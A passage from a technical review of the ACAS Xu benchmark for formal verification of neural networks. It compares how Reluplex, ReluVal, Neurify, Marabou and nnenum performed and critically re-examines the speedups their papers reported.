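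Formal analysis of ACAS X also predates Reluplex. Katz and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jeannin and others, who looked for regions in which a table-based controller could not lead to a collision. Proving properties of networks as large as these was new in 2017.

Bunel and colleagues claimed to have made the first experimental comparison of verification methods. But Katz and colleagues had already compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers, and Pulina and Tacchella had published *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* in 2012. The claim is more defensible if it means a comparison of several programs built for neural networks, on problems from more than one source.

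One of those sources was a rival benchmark to ACAS Xu that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017 with his verifier, Planet. It uses an 80-neuron network that predicts whether two simulated vehicles will collide. Each of its 500 properties requires the prediction to stay the same throughout a box of inputs around one training example. Ehlers generated the properties during a binary search for the largest box that met this requirement, so some are barely true or barely false.

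Bunel and colleagues reused this set, as did the developers of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Ehlers's network contains max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, and Reluplex could read it only after someone had replaced them with ReLUs. For two inputs, the replacement can use the identity

max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b)

This turns one unit into three ReLUs. The new network computes the same function, but a verifier that splits on ReLUs has a different problem to solve.

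In the trial by Bunel and colleagues, most programs could settle every collision-detection property within about ten seconds, but most of them ran out of time on the hardest ACAS Xu instances. The collision-detection set was already almost too easy in its first year to distinguish good programs from better ones.

### Who reused them

Shriver and colleagues list publications that used each of their 19 sets. ACAS Xu has five: the Reluplex paper, the work of Bunel and colleagues, and the papers on the verifiers Neurify, Marabou and nnenum. The collision-detection set has three, and two sets of image-recognition problems have two each. Each of the other 15 has only the publication that introduced it.

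ACAS Xu was thus the most widely reused set on the list, but it was reused only four times. One of those reuses was not independent, since Guy Katz and Kyle Julian worked on both Reluplex and Marabou. The list is also incomplete, because it covers only the verifiers that the DNNV software supports.

A count of this kind measures popularity. It shows that other groups could get the networks to work and thought the results worth publishing, but not that a program which does well on ACAS Xu will do well on other networks, which is what makes a benchmark a good measure. Popularity also leads to further use. Developers who want to show an improvement have to use the problems that earlier developers used, and by 2020 some were giving wide previous use as a reason for choosing ACAS Xu. The count therefore grows whether or not the networks are a good test.

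Some early users worked with a network but did not use the ten properties. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) aimed to find regions of inputs where a network should give the same advisory throughout, without asking an expert to define them. They started with 2,662,704 inputs to one ACAS Xu network, each with a known correct advisory. A clustering program grouped neighbouring inputs, then divided any group with mixed advisories until every group had a single advisory. This produced 7,100 groups with more than one input.

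The team took the 40 densest groups and drew a ball around the centre of each, with a radius equal to the average distance of the group's members from the centre. They then ran Reluplex for up to 12 hours per group to look for an input at which a wrong advisory scored better than the right one. It ruled out every wrong advisory in 18 groups and some of them in nine more, reached no result in three, and found counterexamples in six. These outcomes add up to 36 groups, not 40. In four of the six, counterexamples remained when the team fixed the intruder's heading and both speeds at values typical of the group. Experts on the system accepted these as real errors but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

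Each of the 18 proofs that a group is "safe" covers only about 5% of the group's ball. Reluplex cannot handle straight-line distance, which involves squares, so Gopinath and colleagues measured distance in the proofs by adding up the absolute differences in the five inputs. For the same radius, this gives a smaller region inside the ball. Any counterexample in that region is also in the ball, but a proof applies only to the smaller region, as the team acknowledged. In five dimensions, with a radius of 1, the smaller region has a volume of 2⁵/5! ≈ 0.27, while the ball has a volume of 8π²/15 ≈ 5.26.

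Gopinath and colleagues also describe the network as having eight hidden layers with 300 ReLUs each, which would make 2,400. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Katz and colleagues count eight layers including the input and output, and 300 ReLUs in total.

### Why developers chose them

Other researchers could take up the networks because Katz and colleagues had released them, along with their code. Katz and colleagues had also defined all ten properties in an appendix, so others could reconstruct the test without studying the program. Comparable materials were not always easy to find. Bunel and colleagues used the public versions of Reluplex and Planet but had to write their own program for a third approach because they could find no open-source version. Shriver and colleagues could not find the original files for the test problems of another verifier, MIPVerify.

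Availability does not explain why ACAS Xu was used more than other public sets. Neurify's developers, for example, published 200 properties of DAVE, a network for a self-driving car. Shriver and colleagues thought DAVE could have been a great benchmark, but found that no other verifier had used it. They blamed its format, because the properties were part of Neurify's code.

Yet the ACAS Xu properties were also part of Reluplex's code, and other teams still extracted them. DAVE's size and structure probably also discouraged people from using it. It has 10,276 neurons, some of them in convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole image. Reluplex cannot process such layers. To show that a new program was faster than Reluplex, researchers needed networks that Reluplex could process, and the ACAS Xu networks met that condition by design.

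The networks were also small enough to test on a modest computer. Bunel and colleagues ran each program on a single processor core, with limits of 20 GB of memory and two hours for each of 188 ACAS Xu properties. A program that reached the time limit on every property would have finished in under 16 days.

The link to a real aircraft system appealed to some researchers. Katz and colleagues stress that the networks come from the real world, and Gopinath and colleagues call the system highly safety-critical. But DAVE had a real application too, and Bunel and colleagues valued ACAS Xu for a different reason. Its networks were deeper than Ehlers's, so they thought the set would help show how well verification methods scale. It can do so only to a limited extent, because all 45 networks have the same number of layers and units. They can show which programs handle networks with 300 ReLUs, but not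 how quickly running time grows with network size.

ACAS Xu also stood out for the variety of its properties. Going by Shriver and colleagues' descriptions, 14 of the 19 sets consist entirely of robustness properties around single inputs, most of which concern small changes to an image. The ACAS Xu properties describe recognisable encounters between aircraft, and some cover very large regions. It is less clear how much this variety influenced developers, since the second most reused set, Ehlers's, contains only robustness properties, and the DeepSafe team replaced the ten ACAS Xu properties with robustness checks.

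The 2017 results included proofs, counterexamples and a few unsettled instances, with running times from minutes to days. The mixture of true and false properties exposes programs that favor one answer. A program that declared every property true, for example, would be wrong on every instance with a counterexample. Some later developers named this mixture, the range of running times and the unsolved instances among their reasons for using the set.

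For properties 1 to 4, Katz and colleagues reported total times over many networks, not a time for each one. Researchers who wanted to compare individual instances therefore had to run Reluplex again, as Bunel and colleagues did. Reluplex settled 149 of their 188 properties (79.26%) within two hours. Their own best method, which splits the input domain and uses quick approximate bounds to choose each split, settled 185 within one hour. It matched Reluplex's two-hour result in about a hundredth of the time.

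### Several sets under one name

The 188 properties in that trial do not match the 171 instances in the Reluplex paper. Other researchers have used different selections, and all of these sets are called ACAS Xu.

| Set | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Properties 5 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex paper, 2017 | 45 | 36 | 42 | 42 | 6 | 171 |
| Properties 1 to 4 on every network | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 180 |
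| Competition | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 186 |

The competition set contains 15 instances that the original lacks. Nine check property 2 on the networks whose previous advisory was COC. The other six check properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. For those networks, COC may be the right advisory, so a counterexample would not necessarily indicate a fault. The instances can still test a verifier, which has to find the correct answer whether or not the property is sensible.

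The set of 180 instances is larger than the original but leaves out some of its hardest ones. In 2017, Reluplex took about 877,000 seconds in total on the instances it settled, and 359,000 of those seconds (41%) went to five of the six instances from properties 5 to 10. The sixth, property 7, was one of five instances it could not settle. Results on "ACAS Xu" that cover only properties 1 to 4 therefore leave out a large part of the original difficulty.

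Restoring the six instances makes little difference if the score is the share of instances solved. They make up 3% of the 186, so a program could fail all of them and still score almost 97%. The score depends mainly on properties 1 to 4, each of which accounts for 45 instances.

Time limits can matter more than the choice of instances. Reluplex settled 97% of its instances in its developers' experiment and 79% in the trial by Bunel and colleagues. Most of that gap probably comes from the trial's two-hour limit. In 2017 Reluplex had needed more than two hours for an average proof of property 1 and for every instance it settled from properties 5 to 10. The hardware and the selection of properties may have differed too, so the two percentages are not comparable. Scores can be ranked only when the programs have run on the same instances, with the same time limit and on similar machines.

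### From program code to shared files

For the original experiment, the Reluplex team wrote a custom version of the program for each property. The networks were in separate files, but in Reluplex's own format. To try a different verifier, a researcher had to translate both the network and the property, and usually had to do it again for the next verifier.

Bunel and colleagues wrote software to convert problems between the formats of Reluplex and Planet. Others translated the networks into ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a general file format for neural networks, for use with the verifier RefineZono. But the properties were still part of the program code. By 2021, seven of the 13 verifiers that Shriver and colleagues examined could read at least some ONNX files, but there was no common way to state a property. Only 68 of the 223 feasible pairings of a verifier with a test set worked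 without extra effort.

Their DNNV software takes a network in ONNX and a property in a small language of its own, and translates both for the chosen verifier. If the verifier cannot accept that kind of property, DNNV can build the property into the network by adding extra layers. Property 3, for example, is violated when COC scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. The extra layers would compute

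s = max(0, y_COC − y_WL) + max(0, y_COC − y_WR) + max(0, y_COC − y_SL) + max(0, y_COC − y_SR)

Each term is zero when COC's score is no higher than the score it is compared with, so s is zero exactly when the property is violated. The verifier then only has to prove that s is positive throughout the input region. Such conversions raised the number of working pairings from 68 to 166.

Conversion can also change how much work counts as one instance. DNNV's method turns property 5, which a network can violate in four ways, into four separate problems. Bunel and colleagues instead add max-pooling units to the network to combine the alternatives into a single problem. A reported time for property 5 could therefore be the time for one search or the sum of four.

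Since 2021, the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, has required every network to be in ONNX and every property to be in VNN-LIB, a format for specifications (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A VNN-LIB file describes the conditions a counterexample must meet. It can include alternatives, so one file can cover the four ways to violate property 5, or the two separate ranges of θ in property 6.

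An instance in the competition consists of a network file, a property file and a time limit. In 2025 the developers of CORA, which requires MATLAB, and of nnenum, a Python program, entered the ACAS Xu category without having to translate each other's formats. The shared network format, ONNX, can describe more operations than any one verifier supports, so a verifier may not be able to handle every network. Shriver and colleagues counted 22 supported operations for the family of tools that includes RefineZono, 15 for nnenum and 12 for Marabou. The ACAS Xu networks consist only of weighted sums and ReLUs, so they remain among the easiest for a new verifier to read.

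## ReluVal and Neurify on the benchmark

In 2018 a team at Columbia University published two verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, and compared both with Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex searches for a violating input and uses bounds to shorten the search. ReluVal and Neurify instead compute bounds on the outputs first, and split the problem only where those bounds are too wide to settle the property.

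### Symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) explains ReluVal with a two-input network. The input x is the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and y is the intruder's angle of approach, between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute a = ReLU(2x + 3y) and b = ReLU(x − y). The output, f = a − b, is a steering angle that must be at least 7.

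Plain bound propagation puts a between 11 and 27 and b between 0 and 5, so f lies between 11 − 5 = 6 and 27 − 0 = 27. The lower bound of 6 is too low to prove the property, but no input produces it, because a = 11 requires x = 4 and b = 5 requires x = 6. Plain bound propagation does not track that a and b depend on the same x. The true range is 8 to 26.

A symbolic interval keeps track of this dependence because its lower and upper bounds are formulas in x and y instead of numbers. The input to a is always positive, so both of a's formulas are 2x + 3y. If b were also active throughout the region, both of its formulas would be x − y, and f would equal (2x + 3y) − (x − y) = x + 4y, which is never less than 8.

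But x − y ranges from −1 to 5, so b is active for some inputs and inactive for others, and no single linear formula describes it. In this case, ReluVal drops the formula and keeps only the numbers 0 and 5. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), the paper on Neurify, describes this step and calls it concretization. The lower bound on f is then 2x + 3y − 5, which can be as low as 6. On the full region, the symbolic interval is no better than the plain one.

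The worked example in the ReluVal paper gets a better range, 8 to 27, by keeping x − y as an upper bound on b. This step is invalid because x − y can be less than b. At x = 4 and y = 5, b is 0 but x − y is −1, so the lower bound on f is x + 4y = 24, which is higher than the network's output of 23. The range happens to be correct because the error does not affect the input where f is smallest.

With the rule from the Neurify paper, symbolic intervals start to help once ReluVal bisects the input. Here are the ranges of f before and after cutting y in half at 3:

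| Region | Range of x − y | f with plain intervals | f with symbolic intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| y from 1 to 5 | −1 to 5 | 6 to 27 | 6 to 27 |
| y from 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 20 | 8 to 18 |
| y from 3 to 5 | −1 to 3 | 14 to 27 | 14 to 27 |

For y from 1 to 3, b is always active, so ReluVal can keep b's formula, and the lower bound on f rises to 8. For y from 3 to 5, b is still undecided, but f is at least 14 anyway. These two bounds together prove the property. With plain intervals, the cut would have had to be on x instead. Halving x gives ranges for f of 7 to 25 and 8 to 27, which are only just enough to prove the property.

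### Choosing the cuts and sharing the work

ReluVal chooses which input to bisect by estimating how strongly each one affects the output. It works backwards from the output to bound the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. An active ReLU passes the rate on unchanged, an inactive one reduces it to zero, and an undecided one could do either, so ReluVal multiplies the rate by the interval from 0 to 1. In the example, f changes at a rate between 1 and 2 with x, and between 3 and 4 with y. ReluVal multiplies each input's largest rate by the width of its range, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for x and 4 × 4 = 16 for y. It therefore bisects y, as in the table.

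The gradient can also make bisection unnecessary. If the output always rises or always falls as an input increases, its extremes are at the ends of that input's range, so ReluVal has to check only those two values. In the example, f rises with both inputs, so its minimum is 8, at x = 4 and y = 1, which settles the property without bisection.

If the bounds do not prove the property on a box, ReluVal runs the network on a sample input, by default the box's midpoint. If that input violates the property, ReluVal returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the box in half and repeats the process on each half.

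Wang and colleagues prove that cutting every input range into N equal parts reduces the excess width of the computed output range to at most 2L · w/N, where w is the width of the input region and L limits how much wider the output range can be than the input range. A property that holds with some margin can therefore be proved with enough cuts, but five inputs require N⁵ boxes, and an image with hundreds of inputs would require too many to check.

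The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the method accepts only a box as its input region. Boxes are enough for the ACAS Xu properties, which bound each input separately. Property 6 has two ranges for θ, which a verifier can treat as two boxes.

ReluVal can check each box independently, so it can distribute the boxes among processor cores. Some boxes need many more cuts than others, so in early versions most cores sat idle while a few finished the difficult boxes. Starting a new thread for every box would also have wasted time. Wang and colleagues therefore had the program move work from busy threads to idle ones as it ran.

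ReluVal also guards against the rounding errors that left Reluplex's proofs in doubt. Whenever it computes a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so rounding cannot exclude a value that the network can reach. The range may become slightly too wide, which can make extra cuts necessary.

### ReluVal's results

Wang and colleagues ran both programs on the ten original properties and five new ones. Times in the table are totals in seconds over all the networks for each property.

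| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |
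| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 158 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580 |
| 13 | 1 | over 172,800 | 148 | over 1,166 |
| 14 | 2 | over 172,811 | 289 | over 598 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 36 |

Reluplex had different time limits for different properties, and "over" marks the rows where it reached its limit. Its time for property 8 is probably also a time limit, because it is within a hundredth of a second of 12 hours. Wang and colleagues give no time limit for ReluVal, which settled every property.

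The ReluVal paper reported an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex, but this figure is hard to reproduce from its table of results. For the ten original properties, the mean speed-up is 815 times and the median is 31. Reluplex's total time on them was only 6.4 times ReluVal's. A mean over all 15 properties, weighted by the number of networks, comes to 216 and may be the source of the claim. Nearly two-thirds of that mean comes from property 12, which ReluVal settled in a tenth of a second.

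Wang and colleagues also say that ReluVal proved a property within four hours after Reluplex had failed to settle it in more than five days. The times match those for property 1, although ReluVal took three minutes more than four hours. Both times are totals for 45 networks, with an average per network of about five and a half minutes for ReluVal and at least 2.7 hours for Reluplex. In 2017, Reluplex had timed out on only four of these networks.

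Property 7 is a better example of an instance that only ReluVal could settle. Reluplex had left it unsettled in 2017 and, in the new trial, still had not settled it after 24 hours. ReluVal finished in 2 hours and 34 minutes.

### How much came from the extra cores

ReluVal ran on 16 processor cores according to the paper's description of the implementation, but on eight according to its abstract. Wang and colleagues consider Reluplex hard to run in parallel, so it presumably ran on one core. Sixteen cores can make a program up to 16 times faster without any improvement in its method.

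If ReluVal kept all 16 cores busy, it used more processor time than Reluplex on properties 2, 3 and 9, and more in total on the ten original properties, about 2.8 million core-seconds compared with 1.1 million. If it kept only eight busy, its total was 1.4 million. Reluplex's total understates the time it needed, because it never finished properties 1 and 7.

The number of cores cannot explain ReluVal's results for properties 6, 8 and 10, because it is still 67 to 296 times faster than Reluplex after dividing its speedup by 16. Bunel and colleagues' single-core trial also supports input splitting, since their own program using that method was far faster than Reluplex.

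A method that can use many cores has a practical advantage, since users may not care whether a faster answer comes from a better method or from more cores. But elapsed times are weak evidence of whether input splitting is more efficient than Reluplex's lazy search. Which of the two is more efficient seems to vary among these properties.

ReluVal's own tests of its components are more informative about the method, because they compare versions of the same program. Symbolic intervals reduced running time by up to 99.99% compared with plain intervals and bisection. They also roughly halved the average depth of the cuts, which matters greatly because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Going from 26 levels to 13, for example, reduces the maximum number of boxes from 67 million to about 8,000. Choosing inputs by their influence instead of in a fixed order saved up to 96% of the time,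 and checking for outputs that only rise or only fall saved about 17%.

### How much came from the properties

In total time, ReluVal was 6.4 times faster than Reluplex on the ten original properties and at least 286 times faster on the five that ReluVal's developers added. The average speedup over all 15 therefore depends heavily on which properties they chose to add.

The new properties resemble the old ones:

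- Property 11 requires N(1,1) to give strong right a lower score than COC when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.
- Property 12 requires N(3,3) to advise COC for the distant, slow intruder of property 1.
- Property 13 requires N(1,1) to advise COC for an intruder at least 60,000 feet away, in any direction, when both aircraft are slow.
- Property 14 applies the requirement of property 5, strong right for an intruder on the left, to N(4,1) and N(5,1).
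- Property 15 requires the same two networks to advise strong left for an intruder on the right.

Property 11 tests a verifier's speed but reveals nothing new about the network, because it follows from property 5, which Reluplex had proved in 2017. Property 5 covers the same network and the same region, and requires strong right to have the lowest score.

ReluVal's performance probably depends more on the margin between the scores than on the size of the input region. Size does not explain the results, since property 6 covers a very large region and ReluVal reduced its time from 61 hours to 47 seconds, while property 3 covers a tiny one and the gain was less than twofold. When one advisory is clearly ahead, loose bounds on a large box are enough to prove it, but when two scores are nearly equal, ReluVal has to keep splitting the box until the error in its bounds is smaller than the gap. COC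 may well be ahead by a wide margin when the intruder is far away, as in properties 6 and 10.

The ReluVal paper appears to give the wrong range for θ in property 9. It lists 0.7 to π, as in property 10, whereas Katz and colleagues had used −0.4 to −0.14. The trial probably used the original range, because Reluplex took 17% longer on property 9 than in 2017, about the same increase as on properties 5, 6 and 10.

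### False and missed counterexamples

Wang and colleagues tested property 2 on 34 networks instead of the original 36. They left out N(4,2) and N(5,3), which they say satisfy the property, because Reluplex had reported counterexamples for both that were due to rounding. Katz and colleagues had reported one proof and 35 counterexamples for property 2, so if Wang and colleagues are right, at least one of those counterexamples was false.

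Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known method that searches for an input that makes a network fail by repeatedly adjusting a starting input in the direction that looks most likely to cause a failure. On 40 ACAS Xu instances known to have counterexamples, the attack found counterexamples for six when it used ten random starting points and for 24 when it used 50. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40. The attack's misses show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a property holds. The comparison does not show which program finds counterexamples faster, because Wang and colleagues do not report how long the attack took.

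ReluVal can also continue after the first counterexample and map where a property fails. In one test, the team fixed every input of N(4,1) except the distance, which ranged from 400 to 10,000 feet, and checked whether the network always advised strong right. ReluVal proved that it did up to 6,402 feet and found violations beyond that distance. These violations are not necessarily faults, since a more distant intruder may require a different advisory. The test also set both speeds to 10 feet per second, although the ownship's speed range starts at 100.

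### How Neurify tightens the bounds

ReluVal loses the most information at undecided ReLUs, where it replaces a formula with two numbers. Neurify replaces the ReLU with two parallel lines instead, one above it and one below. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are

lower: u/(u − l) · z  upper: u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Wang and colleagues call this symbolic linear relaxation. Both lines are still formulas in the network's inputs, so the next layer can use them. Each line stays within −ul/(u − l) of the ReLU, whereas ReluVal's upper bound can be wrong by as much as u.

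In the earlier example, the input of b ranges from −1 to 5, so both lines have a slope of 5/6. The greatest error is 5/6 instead of 5. Subtracting the upper line from 2x + 3y gives a lower bound on f of about 7.67, and subtracting the lower line gives an upper bound of about 26.17. The true range is 8 to 26. Neurify can therefore prove that f is at least 7 without any cuts.

Neurify's range sometimes extends below ReluVal's. At z = −1, Neurify's lower line is −5/6, but a ReLU never returns a negative number, so ReluVal's lower bound of zero is tighter there. Rudiger Ehlers's verifier, Planet, had already used a relaxation that includes the zero line. Planet passed the resulting inequalities to a linear solver, but its relaxation was looser than necessary because it estimated l and u with plain intervals.

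### Splitting on ReLUs

When the relaxed bounds cannot settle a property, Neurify splits on an undecided ReLU. It ranks these ReLUs by the gradient of the output with respect to each ReLU's input, since an error at an influential unit has a large effect on the result. The ranking does not account for the size of each unit's error, so a very influential ReLU with a nearly exact relaxation can come before a less influential one with a poor relaxation.

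Wang, Pei and colleagues, in a poster for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, illustrate the split with another small network. Its inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

g = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

The property to prove is that g never exceeds 5.5. The second ReLU is never inactive on this region, since x + 4y cannot be negative, so only the first is undecided. Concretization gives an upper bound of 7 on g, and relaxation reduces it to 5.8, which is still too high. Neurify then considers two cases:

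- If 2x − 3y is positive, g = 3x + y. Its largest value under that condition is about 3.67.
- If 2x − 3y is zero or negative, g = x + 4y, which is at most 5.

Both values are below 5.5, so the property holds. The cut runs along the sloping line 2x = 3y, so the two parts are not boxes. Neurify therefore passes each case to a linear-programming solver, which can use the condition on 2x − 3y.

If the solver finds no solution in either case, the property holds. If it finds one, Neurify runs the real network on that input, because the relaxation can produce false counterexamples. If the violation is real, the search ends. Otherwise, Neurify splits on another ReLU. Once every undecided ReLU has been split, no relaxation remains and the result is exact. With n undecided ReLUs, this takes at most 2ⁿ cases, which Neurify can solve in parallel because they are independent.

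Neurify rounds its bounds outwards, as ReluVal does. But Wang and colleagues describe no similar safeguard for the linear solver, and a proof can depend on the solver's result that no solution exists. Shriver and colleagues note that supporting a new type of property requires changing Neurify's code and recompiling it.

### Neurify's results

Wang and colleagues ran Neurify on eight cores with a one-hour limit per instance. It settled all 178, proving the property in 141 and finding a violation in 37. The total equals the 171 original instances plus seven for properties 11 to 15, so it apparently includes the two networks missing from the ReluVal trial.

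| Property | Neurify (s) | ReluVal's time divided by Neurify's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 16,492 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 601 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 55 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 21 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 564 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 921 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 45.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 38 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 23 | 12.6 |
| 15 | 92 | 9.6 |

Wang and colleagues say that Neurify is on average 20 times faster than ReluVal, but the mean speedup is about 16 times and the median about 10. In total time, Neurify was 9.2 times faster on the ten original properties and 8.7 times faster on the five new ones. Its speedup over ReluVal hardly depends on the set of properties used, unlike ReluVal's speedup over Reluplex.

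Wang and colleagues are less consistent about Neurify's speed-up over Reluplex, giving 5,000 times as the average in one place and as the maximum in another. Their results contradict both claims, since the speed-up was 148,872 times on property 6 and averaged about 14,000 times over all 15 properties. Neurify was at least 59 times faster than Reluplex in total time on the ten original properties.

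The extra cores do not explain Neurify's lead over ReluVal. The times for ReluVal and Reluplex match those in the earlier paper to the last digit, so the team evidently reused them. If ReluVal ran on 16 cores, Neurify used half as many, and the comparison understates its advantage. If both used eight, the comparison is reasonably fair, although other differences between the machines may have had some effect.

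Property 2 took 86% of Neurify's total time on the ten original properties. Most of the networks tested against this property violate it, so Neurify probably spent much of that time finding counterexamples, but the published times do not separate counterexamples from proofs.

Wang and colleagues attribute Neurify's advantage on ACAS Xu to its tighter relaxation, but they do not say outright whether it split the inputs or the ReLUs. The best evidence is in the paper's appendix, which plots the running times of 37 ACAS Xu cases against the depth of the search tree. Each level of that tree is a split on a ReLU, so Neurify apparently split ReLUs on at least these cases. Running time grew exponentially with depth.

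ReluVal and Neurify differ in how they compute bounds and how they split, so one cannot tell from the ACAS Xu times how much each change contributed. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues added Neurify's relaxation to ReluVal and compared this version with the two original programs, but only on networks that classify images.

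## Marabou and nnenum on the benchmark

ReluVal and Neurify owed much of their lead over Reluplex to bounds expressed in terms of the network's inputs at every layer, and some of it to extra processor cores. The Reluplex team added both to its successor, Marabou, published in 2019. nnenum, which came a year later, instead passes whole sets of inputs through the network without approximation.

### What Marabou changed

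Marabou keeps the lazy search of Reluplex, but the team changed three things around it.

The first is the simplex engine, which the team wrote itself to avoid two problems with Reluplex's solver. Reluplex passed its linear equations to GLPK, a free linear programming library, and the constant translation back and forth slowed it down. A general-purpose solver also tends to push each variable to one end of its range, while the value that satisfies a ReLU often lies in between.

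Marabou also tightens bounds across layers. Reluplex derived bounds from one equation or one ReLU at a time. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 5, so is its output. Marabou still does this, but it adds ReluVal's symbolic intervals, which it can recompute whenever the search narrows a range. Recomputing them may show that more ReLUs are permanently active or inactive.

The third change is a divide-and-conquer mode, which adds input splitting to the ReLU splitting of Reluplex. With the settings that the team used on ACAS Xu, it works as follows:

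1. Try to settle the query within five seconds.
2. If time runs out, cut the input region into four parts and put them in a queue, each with a time limit 1.5 times as long.
3. Take the next part from the queue and treat it in the same way.
4. Return SAT as soon as any part contains a violating input, and UNSAT once every part has failed to produce one.

After three rounds of cuts there may be 64 parts, each with a limit of about 17 seconds. Easy parts finish early, so only the hard ones are cut again. The parts are independent and can run on separate cores. According to the Marabou team, the mode can save time even on a single core, because bounds are tighter over a smaller region.

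### Marabou's results

The Marabou team tested Marabou on 180 instances (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), using four cores and a one-hour limit. They describe it as a significant improvement over Reluplex, but Reluplex had no divide-and-conquer mode, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the extra cores.

A later trial suggests that the cores mattered a great deal. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced nnenum's method, reports running Marabou with 12 parallel workers on a laptop with six physical cores. On properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, Marabou was 6 to 10 times as fast as Reluplex had been in 2017. The machines were different, so the ratio is rough, but six cores could account for most of the speedup.

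With four cores, Marabou was generally faster than Planet and slower than ReluVal, both programs from other teams, though it beat ReluVal on some instances. ReluVal's lead shrank as the Marabou team added cores, and with 64 cores Marabou was faster on average. At that setting, both programs settled all the ACAS Xu instances within two hours, except a few on which ReluVal crashed. The team took the four-core result as a sign that Marabou needed more reasoning about the network as a whole.

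Later work went into dividing the problem better. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, let Marabou divide a query either by cutting the input region or by fixing ReLUs as active or inactive. To choose a ReLU, they use its polarity, which measures how evenly the range of its input straddles zero. For a range from l to u it is

(l + u) / (u − l)

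A polarity near 0 means the active and inactive cases are about equally large, so a split produces two problems of similar size. A value near 1 or −1 means one case takes up nearly the whole range, so splitting achieves little. Wu and colleagues also use polarity to decide which case to try first, and they simplify the query in parallel before the search begins.

The team described Marabou 2.0 in 2024. Marabou now also needs less computation for each split, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. When Reluplex split on a ReLU, it had to add an equation for the active case. Marabou gives every ReLU an extra variable from the start, equal to the ReLU's output minus its input. Setting that variable to zero makes the ReLU active, so a split only changes bounds.

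### Star sets

nnenum is short for neural network enumeration. It builds on NNV, a MATLAB program that represents sets of values as star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix G, and a list P of linear conditions:

S = { c + Gα : α satisfies P }

For an ACAS Xu network, α is the five inputs. P describes a region of the input space, while c and G map each input in that region to the values of the current layer. This makes a layer's weighted sums easy to apply. If the layer multiplies by W and adds B, the centre becomes Wc + B, the matrix becomes WG, and P does not change. Describing the set directly by its faces in a 50-dimensional layer would take far more computation, because no efficient method is known for transforming that description.

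The small network from the ReluVal paper shows how a star set passes through a layer. Its inputs are x, from 4 to 6, and y, from 1 to 5. The hidden units are a = ReLU(2x + 3y) and b = ReLU(x − y), and the output is f = a − b. In the input star set, c is zero, G is the identity matrix, and P contains the four limits on x and y. After the weighted sums, the rows of G are (2, 3) and (1, −1).

nnenum then takes the ReLUs one by one. The input to the first is never below 11, so this ReLU is always active and the set stays as it is. The input to the second ranges from −1 to 5, so no single linear formula describes its output, and nnenum has to split the set where x = y:

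- In the active part, P gains the condition x − y ≥ 0 and G stays the same. The output is f = x + 4y, which ranges from 8 to 26.
- In the inactive part, P gains the condition x − y ≤ 0 and the second row of G becomes zero. The output is f = 2x + 3y, which ranges from 20 to 25.

Together the two sets give the exact range, 8 to 26. Without splitting, ReluVal and Neurify could only compute a wider range that contains it.

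Each set that reaches the output corresponds to one path, a combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Most combinations never occur for inputs in the region. Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 paths for property 9 and 484,555 for property 2 on N(4,2). A computer can work through that many if it spends little time on each.

### The optimizations one by one

Most of the running time is spent checking whether a ReLU's input can be positive, negative or both. With a star set, this means solving linear programs over P. Bak and colleagues tried a series of ways to solve fewer of them, and tested each version on all 180 instances with a ten-minute limit. The table shows how many instances each version settled, counted from the published times, and its time in seconds on two instances for N(1,1). Every version except the last used a single thread.

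| Version | Settled, of 180 | Property 3 | Property 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 561 | – |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 526 | – |
| Bounds instead of copies | 131 | 232 | 399 |
| Bounds and a concrete run | 147 | 116 | 166 |
| Bounds and a zonotope | 131 | 125 | 359 |
| Concrete run and zonotope | 147 | 80 | 159 |
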